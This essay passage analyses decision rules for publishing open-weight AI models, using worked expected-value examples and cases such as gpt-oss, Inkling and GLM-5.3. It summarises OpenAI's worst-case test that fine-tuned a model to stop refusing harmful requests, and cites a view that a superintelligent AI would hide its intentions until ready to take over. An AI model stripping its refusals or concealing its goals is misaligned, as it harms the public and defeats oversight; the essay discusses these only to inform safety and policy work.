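Developers and governments seldom publish payoffs or a value for *q* when they decide about open weights, so outsiders have to infer the rule from their statements and actions. Many of these decisions come closest to a threshold rule, which is not one of the four approaches. The decision-maker sets a limit in advance, usually on what a model can do, and commits to a specific response if a model crosses it.

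Many large AI companies have adopted policies built on such thresholds since a 2024 summit in Seoul. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes them as nested if-then commitments. A company might offer a model only to verified users if it crosses a lower threshold, and might not release it publicly if it crosses a higher one. Nearly all the published policies have thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang adds that it is unclear whether companies would keep these commitments under pressure.

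A threshold can replace repeated expected-value calculations. In the worked example, immediate release has the highest expected value when *q* is below about 8.6%. If a higher score on a test of dangerous abilities always means a higher *q*, some score corresponds to 8.6%, and the developer can compare each new model's score with that one instead of estimating *q* again. But the threshold is right only while the payoffs stay the same, and it should be lower if losses in the severe world are larger.

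### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open language models since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company investigated whether attackers could retrain the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model with High capability in biology gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. The company also asked whether release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

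*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. It then trained the model to search the web and answer specialist questions for biology, and trained it on 264 hacking puzzles for cybersecurity. The paper assumes an attacker who has technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

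They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with three leading Chinese open models. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and below it on the others. On four outside tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above the open model DeepSeek R1. It could not match human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model scored below o3 on the hacking puzzles, and neither model could complete the attacks on simulated networks without hints.

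OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. The company also concluded that release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model scored close to the retrained gpt-oss.

Let *C*(*a*) be the model's measured ability after an attacker modifies it by method *a*, *T* the High threshold, *B* the ability of the best existing open model and *ε* the largest advance that counts as insignificant. The two tests are then

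max over *a* of *C*(*a*) < *T*, and

[max over *a* of *C*(*a*)] − *B* ≤ *ε*.

Taking the maximum gives a worst-case estimate of ability, but the choice still depends on a threshold. Following maximin would have meant withholding the weights unless the results completely ruled out the severe world. The tests also leave out how likely an attack is and how much good the release would do, so a model that thousands of hospitals need would face the same limits as one that nobody needs.

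OpenAI said that the results contributed to its decision, but it did not describe the decision as following this rule. Wallace and colleagues note that a final judgment also depends on threat models and available safeguards. It is a fairly safe inference that a High result would have stopped the release. A month earlier, OpenAI had treated its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and released it with extra protections, many of which would not work once people could download the weights. It is less clear that a significant advance over other open models would have stopped the release by itself.

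The maximum covers only the methods that OpenAI tried, so a determined attacker might do better. Wallace and colleagues mention that their training data were limited, their software tools were simple, and attackers could train the model on hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers might also succeed more often by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching open-source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

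The comparison with other open models errs in the opposite direction. OpenAI retrained only its own model, so it underestimated what attackers could get from the others and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

### The most open option the evidence supports

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in the summer of 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) explains that neither was among the most capable models available, so the company concentrated on marginal risk, the risk that release would add to that already posed by existing open models. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and retrained the models to see how dangerous they could become. It concluded that any added risk was unlikely to be material.

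The company considers it important, but "not sufficient", that a model does not advance the most dangerous abilities already available. It also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, its customisability or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. Two models can get the same score on a test of dangerous knowledge, but if one runs on much cheaper hardware, more people could misuse it.

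Thinking Machines Lab proposes releasing future models in stages, choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each one. The stages could include monitored hosted access, retraining on the company's own servers, and access for vetted defenders. The company expects that some models it holds back could become safe to publish as defences improve, so it treats withholding partly as a way to wait for evidence.

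This principle amounts to choosing the most open option whose risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer accepts an expected loss of up to 20 from the severe world. In the worked example, that loss is 400*q* for immediate release and 80*q* for staged release. The developer would release immediately if *q* were at most 5%, stage the release if it were between 5% and 25%, and withhold the weights if it were higher. The expected-value rule allows immediate release up to 8.6% and staged release up to 46.7%, because it weighs the benefits of release against the losses.

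The principle can also be less cautious than maximizing expected value. Suppose staged release were worth 99 in the mild world instead of 70, because the steps caused almost no delay. Immediate release would then have the highest expected value only if *q* were below about 0.3%. A developer following the principle would still release immediately at any *q* up to 5%, because the principle compares each option with a limit and ignores how much more immediate release is worth than staged release.

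Thinking Machines Lab says that each stage should widen access only when the evidence supports doing so, which puts the burden of proof on those who favor openness. How strict this principle is depends on what the company counts as support. Inkling was a comparatively easy case because similar models were already public. The company's decision about a model with new dangerous abilities would show how much evidence it requires.

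### When a developer cannot rule danger out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as a hosted model in May 2025, it required evidence that the model was safe enough to go without stricter protections. Lacking that evidence, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which made the weights harder to steal and limited the help that users could get with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for these protections, but it could not clearly rule this out, as it had been able to do for earlier models.

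Two developers can respond differently to the same test if one acts on its best estimate and the other requires danger to be ruled out. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 50, and the best estimate of a model's true score is 45, with a plausible range of 38 to 52. The first developer would treat the model as below the threshold, but the second would not, because the true score could be as high as 52.

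Anthropic gave up relatively little by taking precautions, since it could still sell access to the model. Suppose such safeguards lose 3 in the mild world and save 297 in the severe one. Using them has the higher expected value whenever *q* is above 1%. Their largest regret is also smaller, 3 instead of 297, and their worst case is better if the severe world is worse than the mild one even with the safeguards. All three rules therefore lead to the same choice, so we can't tell from the decision which of them, if any, Anthropic was following. With open weights, a developer that couldn't rule out danger would have to give up the benefits of publication altogether, and the rules would be much more likely to lead to different choices.

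Ruling out danger is also getting harder. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that clearly ruling out its next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". In the same month, the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, a developer that requires proof of safety will never publish a leading model, however low *q* is, while one that publishes unless tests prove danger will eventually publish a model whose dangers the tests missed.

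### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A small group of partners got access first. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, as saying that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety reasons for delaying open weights before.

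This could have been a staged release, which a bad result can stop, or a defender-first window, which ends on a set date. Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance, which suggests a window. But according to a later framework that Z.ai staff co-wrote, the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations, which sounds more like a staged release. Neither the announcement nor the framework includes a result that would have led Z.ai to keep the weights closed.

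Two weeks is a very short head start for defenders. With the central values in Commey's model, a two-week window would succeed only about 9% of the time, compared with 70% for a one-year window. The delay could still have been useful for finding faults in the AI model.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that the selected defenders who got Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. That limited release resembles a defender-first window, but with no promised publication date.

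### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 and the replies

In an analysis published in late September, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious users could do. Vonk (2026) gives the main figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. On a harder set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2, released two months before GLM-5.3, scored zero.

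These figures lead to opposite conclusions about marginal risk, depending on the baseline. GLM-5.3 added nothing beyond the best model in existence, Mythos Preview, which was slightly better. But it did add an ability missing from GLM-5.2, which attackers could already download. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is closer to the definition of marginal risk, since most attackers could not use Mythos Preview. An attacker who could trick or steal their way into a closed model would gain less from GLM-5.3.

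Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open model. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though behind the leading models.

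The public debate that followed was mostly not about the measurements. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a dispute between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants more caution. Both have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells hosted access. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing the concentration of power the clearest argument for openness. Other defenders compare open models to the Linux operating system, where a large community finds and fixes flaws.

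These arguments concern the benefits of release, so someone could accept every figure in Anthropic's report and still make them. A capability threshold reflects these arguments only if the developer considers them when setting it.

### How Chinese developers and authorities decide

The framework that Z.ai helped to write appeared in November 2026. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Concordia AI and Z.ai, sort models into three zones:

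| Zone | Risk | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after malicious retraining | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with protective measures | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend release |

Tse and colleagues propose a threshold rule that, like OpenAI's tests, uses worst-case estimates. They recommend that developers judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get from it, compare it with existing tools, and set lower thresholds for open models than for hosted ones. A release exceeds the threshold when the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it and the conditions of its use together create more risk than society can absorb.

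Better defences can therefore move a model from yellow to green. But defences differ between countries, and anyone with an internet connection can download public weights. A developer that judges the risk by a well-defended country may publish a model whose misuse hospitals elsewhere cannot cope with.

The framework leaves the final classification to a holistic judgment, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. It reserves full publication for green-zone models, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in full. Fasano and colleagues easily got past the model's safeguards, but that is not decisive under this later standard, because a green model has to be acceptable without safeguards. The dispute would be about whether GLM-5.3's cyber abilities meet that condition. Tse and colleagues leave out the danger of AI escaping human control, which dominated Greenblatt's calculation, because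 they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

Chinese authorities have not published a comparable rule for open weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights but has not. Webster infers that officials did not consider the risk from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. The official position is that development and security deserve equal emphasis. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged openness and called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

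Some of the benefits Webster lists are specific to China. Open models bring Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors and talent to Chinese start-ups, and undercut expensive American services. He doubts the common suggestion that the Communist Party will fear dissidents with open models, because the state already monitors the domestic internet closely and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change the policy.

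If Webster is right, Beijing is weighing costs against benefits, which is closer to an expected-value rule than a precautionary one. But he bases this on conversations with experts and on the government's inaction, which could also be due to disagreement among officials.

### American monitoring

In *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, part of its July 2024 report on open weights, the US NTIA wrote that models were changing too fast to conclude whether open ones posed more marginal risks than benefits. It referred to research on deep uncertainty and listed several ways of dealing with it, including mapping possible futures and making plans with set times for re-evaluation. A note cites RAND's work on robust decision-making.

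The agency recommended monitoring the risks and preparing to act on them, but did not recommend restricting open weights at that time. This approach comes closest to the adaptive strategies that robust decision-making often favours, although the agency named the methods without using them to test its options against many futures.

A developer that monitors the evidence before deciding keeps its weights closed in the meantime, but a government that monitors lets developers continue to publish. The government can still restrict future models, but it loses the chance to restrict those released while it waits. This mattered less in 2024, when open models were much weaker. Zhang finds that governments recognise restriction as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. Without one, a government that intends only to monitor can end up permitting every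 release.

Since then, American policy has become more favourable to open weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and let developers decide whether to publish. CAISI has continued the monitoring by testing leading Chinese models after their release. The government has been stricter with some closed models. In June 2026 it allowed only citizens to access Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. A day later, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 for anyone in the world to download.

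Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports that by August the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose between American and Chinese AI. These measures concern who leads in AI as much as how people might misuse it. They have little effect on weights that a Chinese company has already published, because they apply to things a government can still control, such as access to hosted models and agreements with allies.

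### Many small steps

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab compare a new model with models people can already use, and Z.ai's framework includes the same comparison. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous abilities, serious misuse becomes practical at 80, and developers publish any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best open model at the time. Ten successive releases could then raise the best score to 80 without any of them breaking the rule.

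| Release | Score | Gain over the best open model | Gain over the starting point |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| Fifth | 65 | 3 | 15 |
| Sixth | 68 | 3 | 18 |
| Tenth | 80 | 3 | 30 |

The cyber abilities of the best open models improved quickly in the summer of 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model when it came out in June. By July, CAISI had found that Kimi K3 was better, and GLM-5.3 took the lead in August. A developer that now publishes a model as capable as GLM-5.3 can truthfully say that it adds little to what open models can already do. So the developer least worried about misuse sets the standard for everyone else, much as the most optimistic one does in the unilateralist's curse.

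Still, a good argument for the marginal comparison is that withholding the next model does not remove earlier ones from people's computers, so a developer that wants to know the effect of its own choice should count only what that choice adds. But developers usually measure this on the day of release. If publishing a model makes it easier for others to justify the next step, the harm from that step is partly an effect of the first release. A developer that left this out would underestimate its marginal risk, even by the ordinary definition.

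Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of releases does not gradually reach dangerous levels without any clear jump. OpenAI's High threshold is absolute, since it stays the same however many models others publish. Tse and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing whether the accumulated gains should change the threshold for release. The baseline could also stay fixed for a year or two. With a limit of 15 points above the starting point, the sixth release in the table would fail.

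An absolute limit works only if most developers observe it. Once one developer has published a model above the limit, another that withholds a similar model still gives up the benefits of openness but prevents much less harm. That developer will then be under pressure to raise its limit to match what is already public, which would turn the absolute test back into a marginal one.

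## How much of the dispute over open weights comes from the rule?

With the payoffs in the worked example and a *q* of 1%, the four approaches between them recommend all three options. Developers who agree on every fact and payoff can therefore still disagree about whether to publish.

| Approach | *q* = 1% | *q* = 20% | *q* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Release | Staged release | Withhold |
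| Maximin | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Minimax regret | Staged release | Staged release | Staged release |
| Robust test | Staged release | Staged release | Staged release |

The last row uses the earlier test with five values of *q* and a tolerance of 30, so it doesn't depend on a single estimate. When *q* is 20%, every approach except maximin favours staged release. When *q* is 60%, expected value and maximin both favour withholding. The four approaches never all agree in this example, because maximin and minimax regret don't use *q* and favour different options.

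### What would change each verdict

Bayes' rule offers a way to measure the gap between expected value and maximin. The odds of the severe world after seeing some evidence are

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | severe world) / P(evidence | mild world).

Withholding has the highest expected value once *q* passes 46.7%, or odds of 7 to 8. A developer who starts with a *q* of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, would need evidence about 87 times (99 × 7/8) as likely in the severe world as in the mild one to reach that threshold. An alarm from a test would be strong enough evidence if the test raised one 87% of the time in the severe world and only 1% of the time in the mild one. The table shows the ratio needed for other starting values of *q*.

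| Starting *q* | For staged release to become best | For withholding to become best |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 94 | 874 |
| 1% | 9.3 | 87 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 17 |
| 20% | Already best | 3.5 |

Few single results are that strong. The forecasters who considered an imaginary laboratory trial with a fivefold difference in success rates would have raised their median estimate of yearly risk only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Yearly risk is not the same as *q*, but if each such result raised a developer's odds in the same proportion, moving *q* from 1% past 46.7% would take six independent results.

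A larger loss has the same effect as stronger evidence. If *q* stays at 1% and staged release always loses a fifth as much as immediate release, withholding becomes best when immediate release would lose about 34,650 in the severe world, also 87 times the original 400. Someone who thinks an attack would be ten times as bad needs only a tenth as much evidence to favor withholding. So two people who both maximize expected value can disagree as much about the harm of an attack as about its likelihood.

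Maximin and minimax regret respond to evidence only if it changes the payoffs or rules out a world. Suppose staged release again loses a fifth as much as immediate release in the severe world. Minimax regret then recommends immediate release if its loss in that world is below 30, staged release if that loss is between 30 and 500, and withholding if it is above 500. Maximin still recommends withholding however small the loss is. Evidence that attacks are very unlikely therefore gives an opponent of release who uses maximin no reason to change position. That opponent would need evidence that the attack is impossible, or that withholding could itself lead to a worse outcome.

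But people's estimates of the danger can differ as much as the rules do. The middle half of the forecasters' answers in the 2026 survey spanned a factor of 200. If two developers disagreed about *q* by the same factor, one might put it at 0.3% and the other at 60%. If both followed the expected-value rule, the first would publish and the second would withhold. We couldn't tell from their decisions alone whether they disagreed about the rule or about the danger, but we might be able to tell from their reasons.

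### Two responses to a lack of consensus

Some people treat missing evidence as a reason to permit release. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, points out how little experts agreed on in the 2025 International AI Safety Report. They disagreed widely about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, and there was no scientific consensus on whether AI would be used to manipulate public opinion. It was also unclear whether AI would help cyber attackers more than defenders, or how much it would help someone trying to make a pandemic pathogen.

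The writer concludes that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if the evidence meets "a minimum threshold of confidence" and nobody could reduce the risk at a lower cost. The argument also relies on the factual claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. GLM-5.3's abilities have since made that claim hard to defend for cyberattacks. Someone who applies the same standard of evidence could now support a restriction that the writer opposed in 2025.

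In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel respond to similar gaps with caution. They object that developers decide alone whether to publish, without shared standards, and that the dangers may become clear only after a major misuse. They want more advanced models to meet stricter conditions before release. Without substantial progress on safeguards, standards and society's defences, they write, each new open model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". They too cite the International AI Safety Report, but for its warning that future open models would probably help even moderately skilled attackers.

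In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose basing decisions about openness on "demonstrated safety" and the context of the risk, and restricting access when credible threats of misuse exist. These two standards can conflict. A model that hasn't been shown to be safe would fail the first but pass the second if there were no credible threat of misuse.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which arises because AI improves quickly while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts too early may adopt useless or harmful measures, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The report leaves this dilemma unresolved because it doesn't recommend specific policies, though Bengio and colleagues do think developers should evaluate the risks before publishing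 weights. They also say that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. But they say this depends on the decision-maker's tolerance for risk, so two governments could agree with the whole assessment and still adopt different laws.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding a lot of evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers tend to study the harms that are easiest to measure. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it broke apart during its tenth launch.

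A small calculation supports part of their argument. Suppose a developer with a *q* of 5% commissions a study that would find evidence of danger 20% of the time in the severe world and never in the mild one. If the study finds nothing, *q* falls to about 4%, so a true report of "no evidence of serious harm" should barely change anyone's mind.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. They argue that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. It is also a reason to adopt process rules, such as requirements to register models, have outsiders assess them and report incidents, because these produce evidence and usually cost little. A ban on publishing weights would be a substantive rule, so their argument supports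 learning more about open models but doesn't settle whether to allow them in the meantime.

### How a burden of proof decides

A burden of proof determines what happens while the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a government can only permit or forbid immediate release, with the payoffs in the worked example. Permitting release has the higher expected value when *q* is below 20%. If everyone agreed on *q*, the government could decide by comparing it with 20%, and it wouldn't matter which side bore the burden of proof.

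Now suppose experts agree only on a range for *q*. If the whole range is above 20%, a government forbids release whatever its default, and if the whole range is below 20%, it permits release. If the range includes 20%, it follows its default.

| Accepted range of *q* | Permitted by default | Forbidden by default |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | Permit | Permit |
| 1% to 50% | Permit | Forbid |
| 30% to 50% | Forbid | Forbid |

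The default matters only in the middle row, where the experts disagree about whether the danger is above or below 20%. The government that forbids release by default is following maxmin expected utility, since it judges release by the least favourable *q* in the range, while the one that permits release by default judges it by the most favourable *q*. The same lack of consensus can therefore support both conclusions, and each government could describe its policy as following the evidence.

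A burden of proof can also reflect an unstated judgment about the payoffs. Suppose one government forbids release only if it is more than 60% sure of the severe world, and another permits release only if it is at least 98% sure of the mild one. If both maximize expected value and agree that release gains 100 units in the mild world, the first is acting as if release would lose about 67 units in the severe world, and the second as if it would lose 4,900. If they stated these losses, it would be clear whether they disagree about how to treat uncertainty or only about how bad an attack would be.

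Some standards of proof may be impossible to meet. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants governments to depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. Testing can't fully reveal marginal risk, so governments that took this standard literally could permit releases indefinitely, just as they could block releases indefinitely by demanding proof of safety.

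A more flexible standard requires stronger evidence for more committal steps. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which seventeen researchers signed, applies this standard to governments considering highly committal policies. Publishing the weights is the most committal step a developer can take, because nobody can recall them the way a government can repeal a law. The same standard therefore gives governments a reason to hesitate before restricting release and developers a reason to hesitate before publishing. Someone can consistently believe that the law should allow a release and that the company shouldn't go ahead with it.

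People on different sides come closest to agreement on testing. The AI Frontiers guest writer would accept, if necessary, a requirement that frontier developers get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision. Casper and colleagues want similar rules for frontier systems in general. Governments could act on this agreement now, but they would still need to decide what happens when a test can't show whether a model is dangerous.

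### Disagreements under a shared rule

Much of the public argument is about facts, so people who used the same rule would still disagree. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, thinks the most urgent disputes over AI policy are ultimately about whether AI is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. Their opponents expect AI systems to start improving themselves and become dangerous faster than laws and institutions can adapt.

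Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They report that Thompson, a journalist, agrees that AI will change labour markets slowly, but thinks its dangers are different because even developers don't know which ones will emerge. Thompson thinks this uncertainty could justify "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

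Part of their reply is about the burden of proof. They consider a government intervention more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. A ban on open weights would have at least the first two, since it would act before an attack and restrict developers rather than attackers.

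The rest is about whether restrictions would work. Controls on nuclear weapons were very expensive but partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no comparable bottleneck for AI, and they think capable adversaries can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach, a government would have to restrict open weights and even hosted access, then keep adding controls as AI improved. They cite American limits on encryption software as a warning. The US government investigated a programmer for releasing it, but courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

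Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers may have the advantage for a while, and that restricting advanced models might help in the short run. Someone could therefore accept the burden of proof they propose and still favour a restriction, if a few months would give hospitals and power companies enough time to repair their systems, while someone who rejects it could oppose the restriction because a few months would achieve nothing. In each case, the length of the delay and what defenders can do in that time would matter more than the rule.

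Estimates of that delay go out of date quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that the Chinese company Moonshot released a near-frontier open model ten weeks later. Amodei could still be right, since a model can be close to the frontier in general but further behind in cyberattacks. In July, AISI estimated the delay for cyber tasks at four to seven months.

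People also draw different conclusions from the same lag. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites AISI's figures and argues that the United States should develop safer open models rather than leave the field to China. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* emphasises that a company can cut off only its own customers. Attackers can use the many open models already available, and most developers of the strongest ones are outside the US government's reach. If that is right, an American developer prevents less harm by withholding its weights, whichever rule it follows.

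In July 2026, the industry was divided over whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights. In the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once the weights are public. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that open models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities.

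Amodei answered three days later in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He opposes a ban on open models and thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing about criminals. But he considers it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more than defenders. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

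Here the facts and the burden of proof are hard to separate. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests to reveal the danger before anyone is harmed. Waiting for demonstrated harm carries little risk if defenders usually gain more than attackers from a release. But if biology favors attackers as much as Amodei fears, the first demonstrated harm could be a pandemic, and by then it would be too late to withhold the model involved.

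People who use the same rule can also reach different decisions because they value openness differently. Suppose two governments both put *q* at 10%. With the original payoffs, staged release has the higher expected value, 55 against 50 for immediate release. If one government thinks that preventing a few companies from controlling AI doubles the benefits in the mild world, its expected values are 118 for staged release and 140 for immediate release. It would then permit immediate release, even though it is as worried about misuse as the other government.

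People who fear the same thing can still disagree about open weights. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open weights as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. Amodei also worries most about authoritarian governments, but he expects the danger to come from models they build and may never publish. He thinks open weights are irrelevant to that threat, so he would rather restrict the sale of advanced chips.

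Loss of control has a similar effect. Greenblatt's estimate, for example, would count against release if he expected open models to make an AI takeover more likely instead of less. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander would push for pre-emptive action only where waiting for the first warning would be too late. He thinks this is true of an AI takeover, because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not of criminals using open weights for hacking. He gets opposite answers from the same rule because he expects only the hacking to give a warning.

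### Do people choose rules that suit them?

A company that profits from open models has a reason to demand strong evidence before anyone restricts them, and one that sells hosted access has a reason to demand proof of safety. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides dominates the debate and hides its complexities.

The best historical evidence that people use standards of proof this way comes from other industries. Casper and colleagues describe how tobacco and fossil-fuel companies emphasised scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. To show how similar the language can be, they ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations: 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress about an AI bill. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who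 had helped with its campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof a formula for inaction and delay.

The evidence for AI is weaker. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen people who signed *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose, including with companies that regulation might affect. The article should have disclosed them, but they don't show that the five adopted their standard of evidence because of those affiliations, and the other twelve signed the same text. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as one group.

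Commercial interests can't fully explain the positions on the July letter, though at first they seemed to. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Casado's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was one of those signatories. But Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, which both depend on closed models, signed within days. Anthropic was then the only frontier laboratory that had declined, even though its business is similar to theirs. Signing a letter also requires little of a company and doesn't commit it to publishing its best model.

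Developers' changes of position are also suggestive. Meta once promoted open models as a way to control its own destiny, but by August 2025 it was citing new safety concerns as a reason to keep its most capable models closed. OpenAI had moved the other way by publishing gpt-oss, a model less capable than its closed ones. A change like Meta's could reflect commercial interest, but an honest developer would also make it if more capable models raised its estimate of *q*.

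It is easier to check whether people apply their standard consistently than to discover their motives. AI Frontiers' guest writer rejects restrictions based on speculative risks, but also predicts an uncertain harm by warning that restrictions could lead to "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent AI from a few companies. Conversely, people who want proof that publication is safe rarely ask for proof that withholding is safe, although withholding could leave defenders without a model they need. Either side could defend treating the two harms differently by showing that one is easier to undo. Nobody can recall published weights. A government can try to break up a monopoly, but the monopoly may become too powerful to break up.
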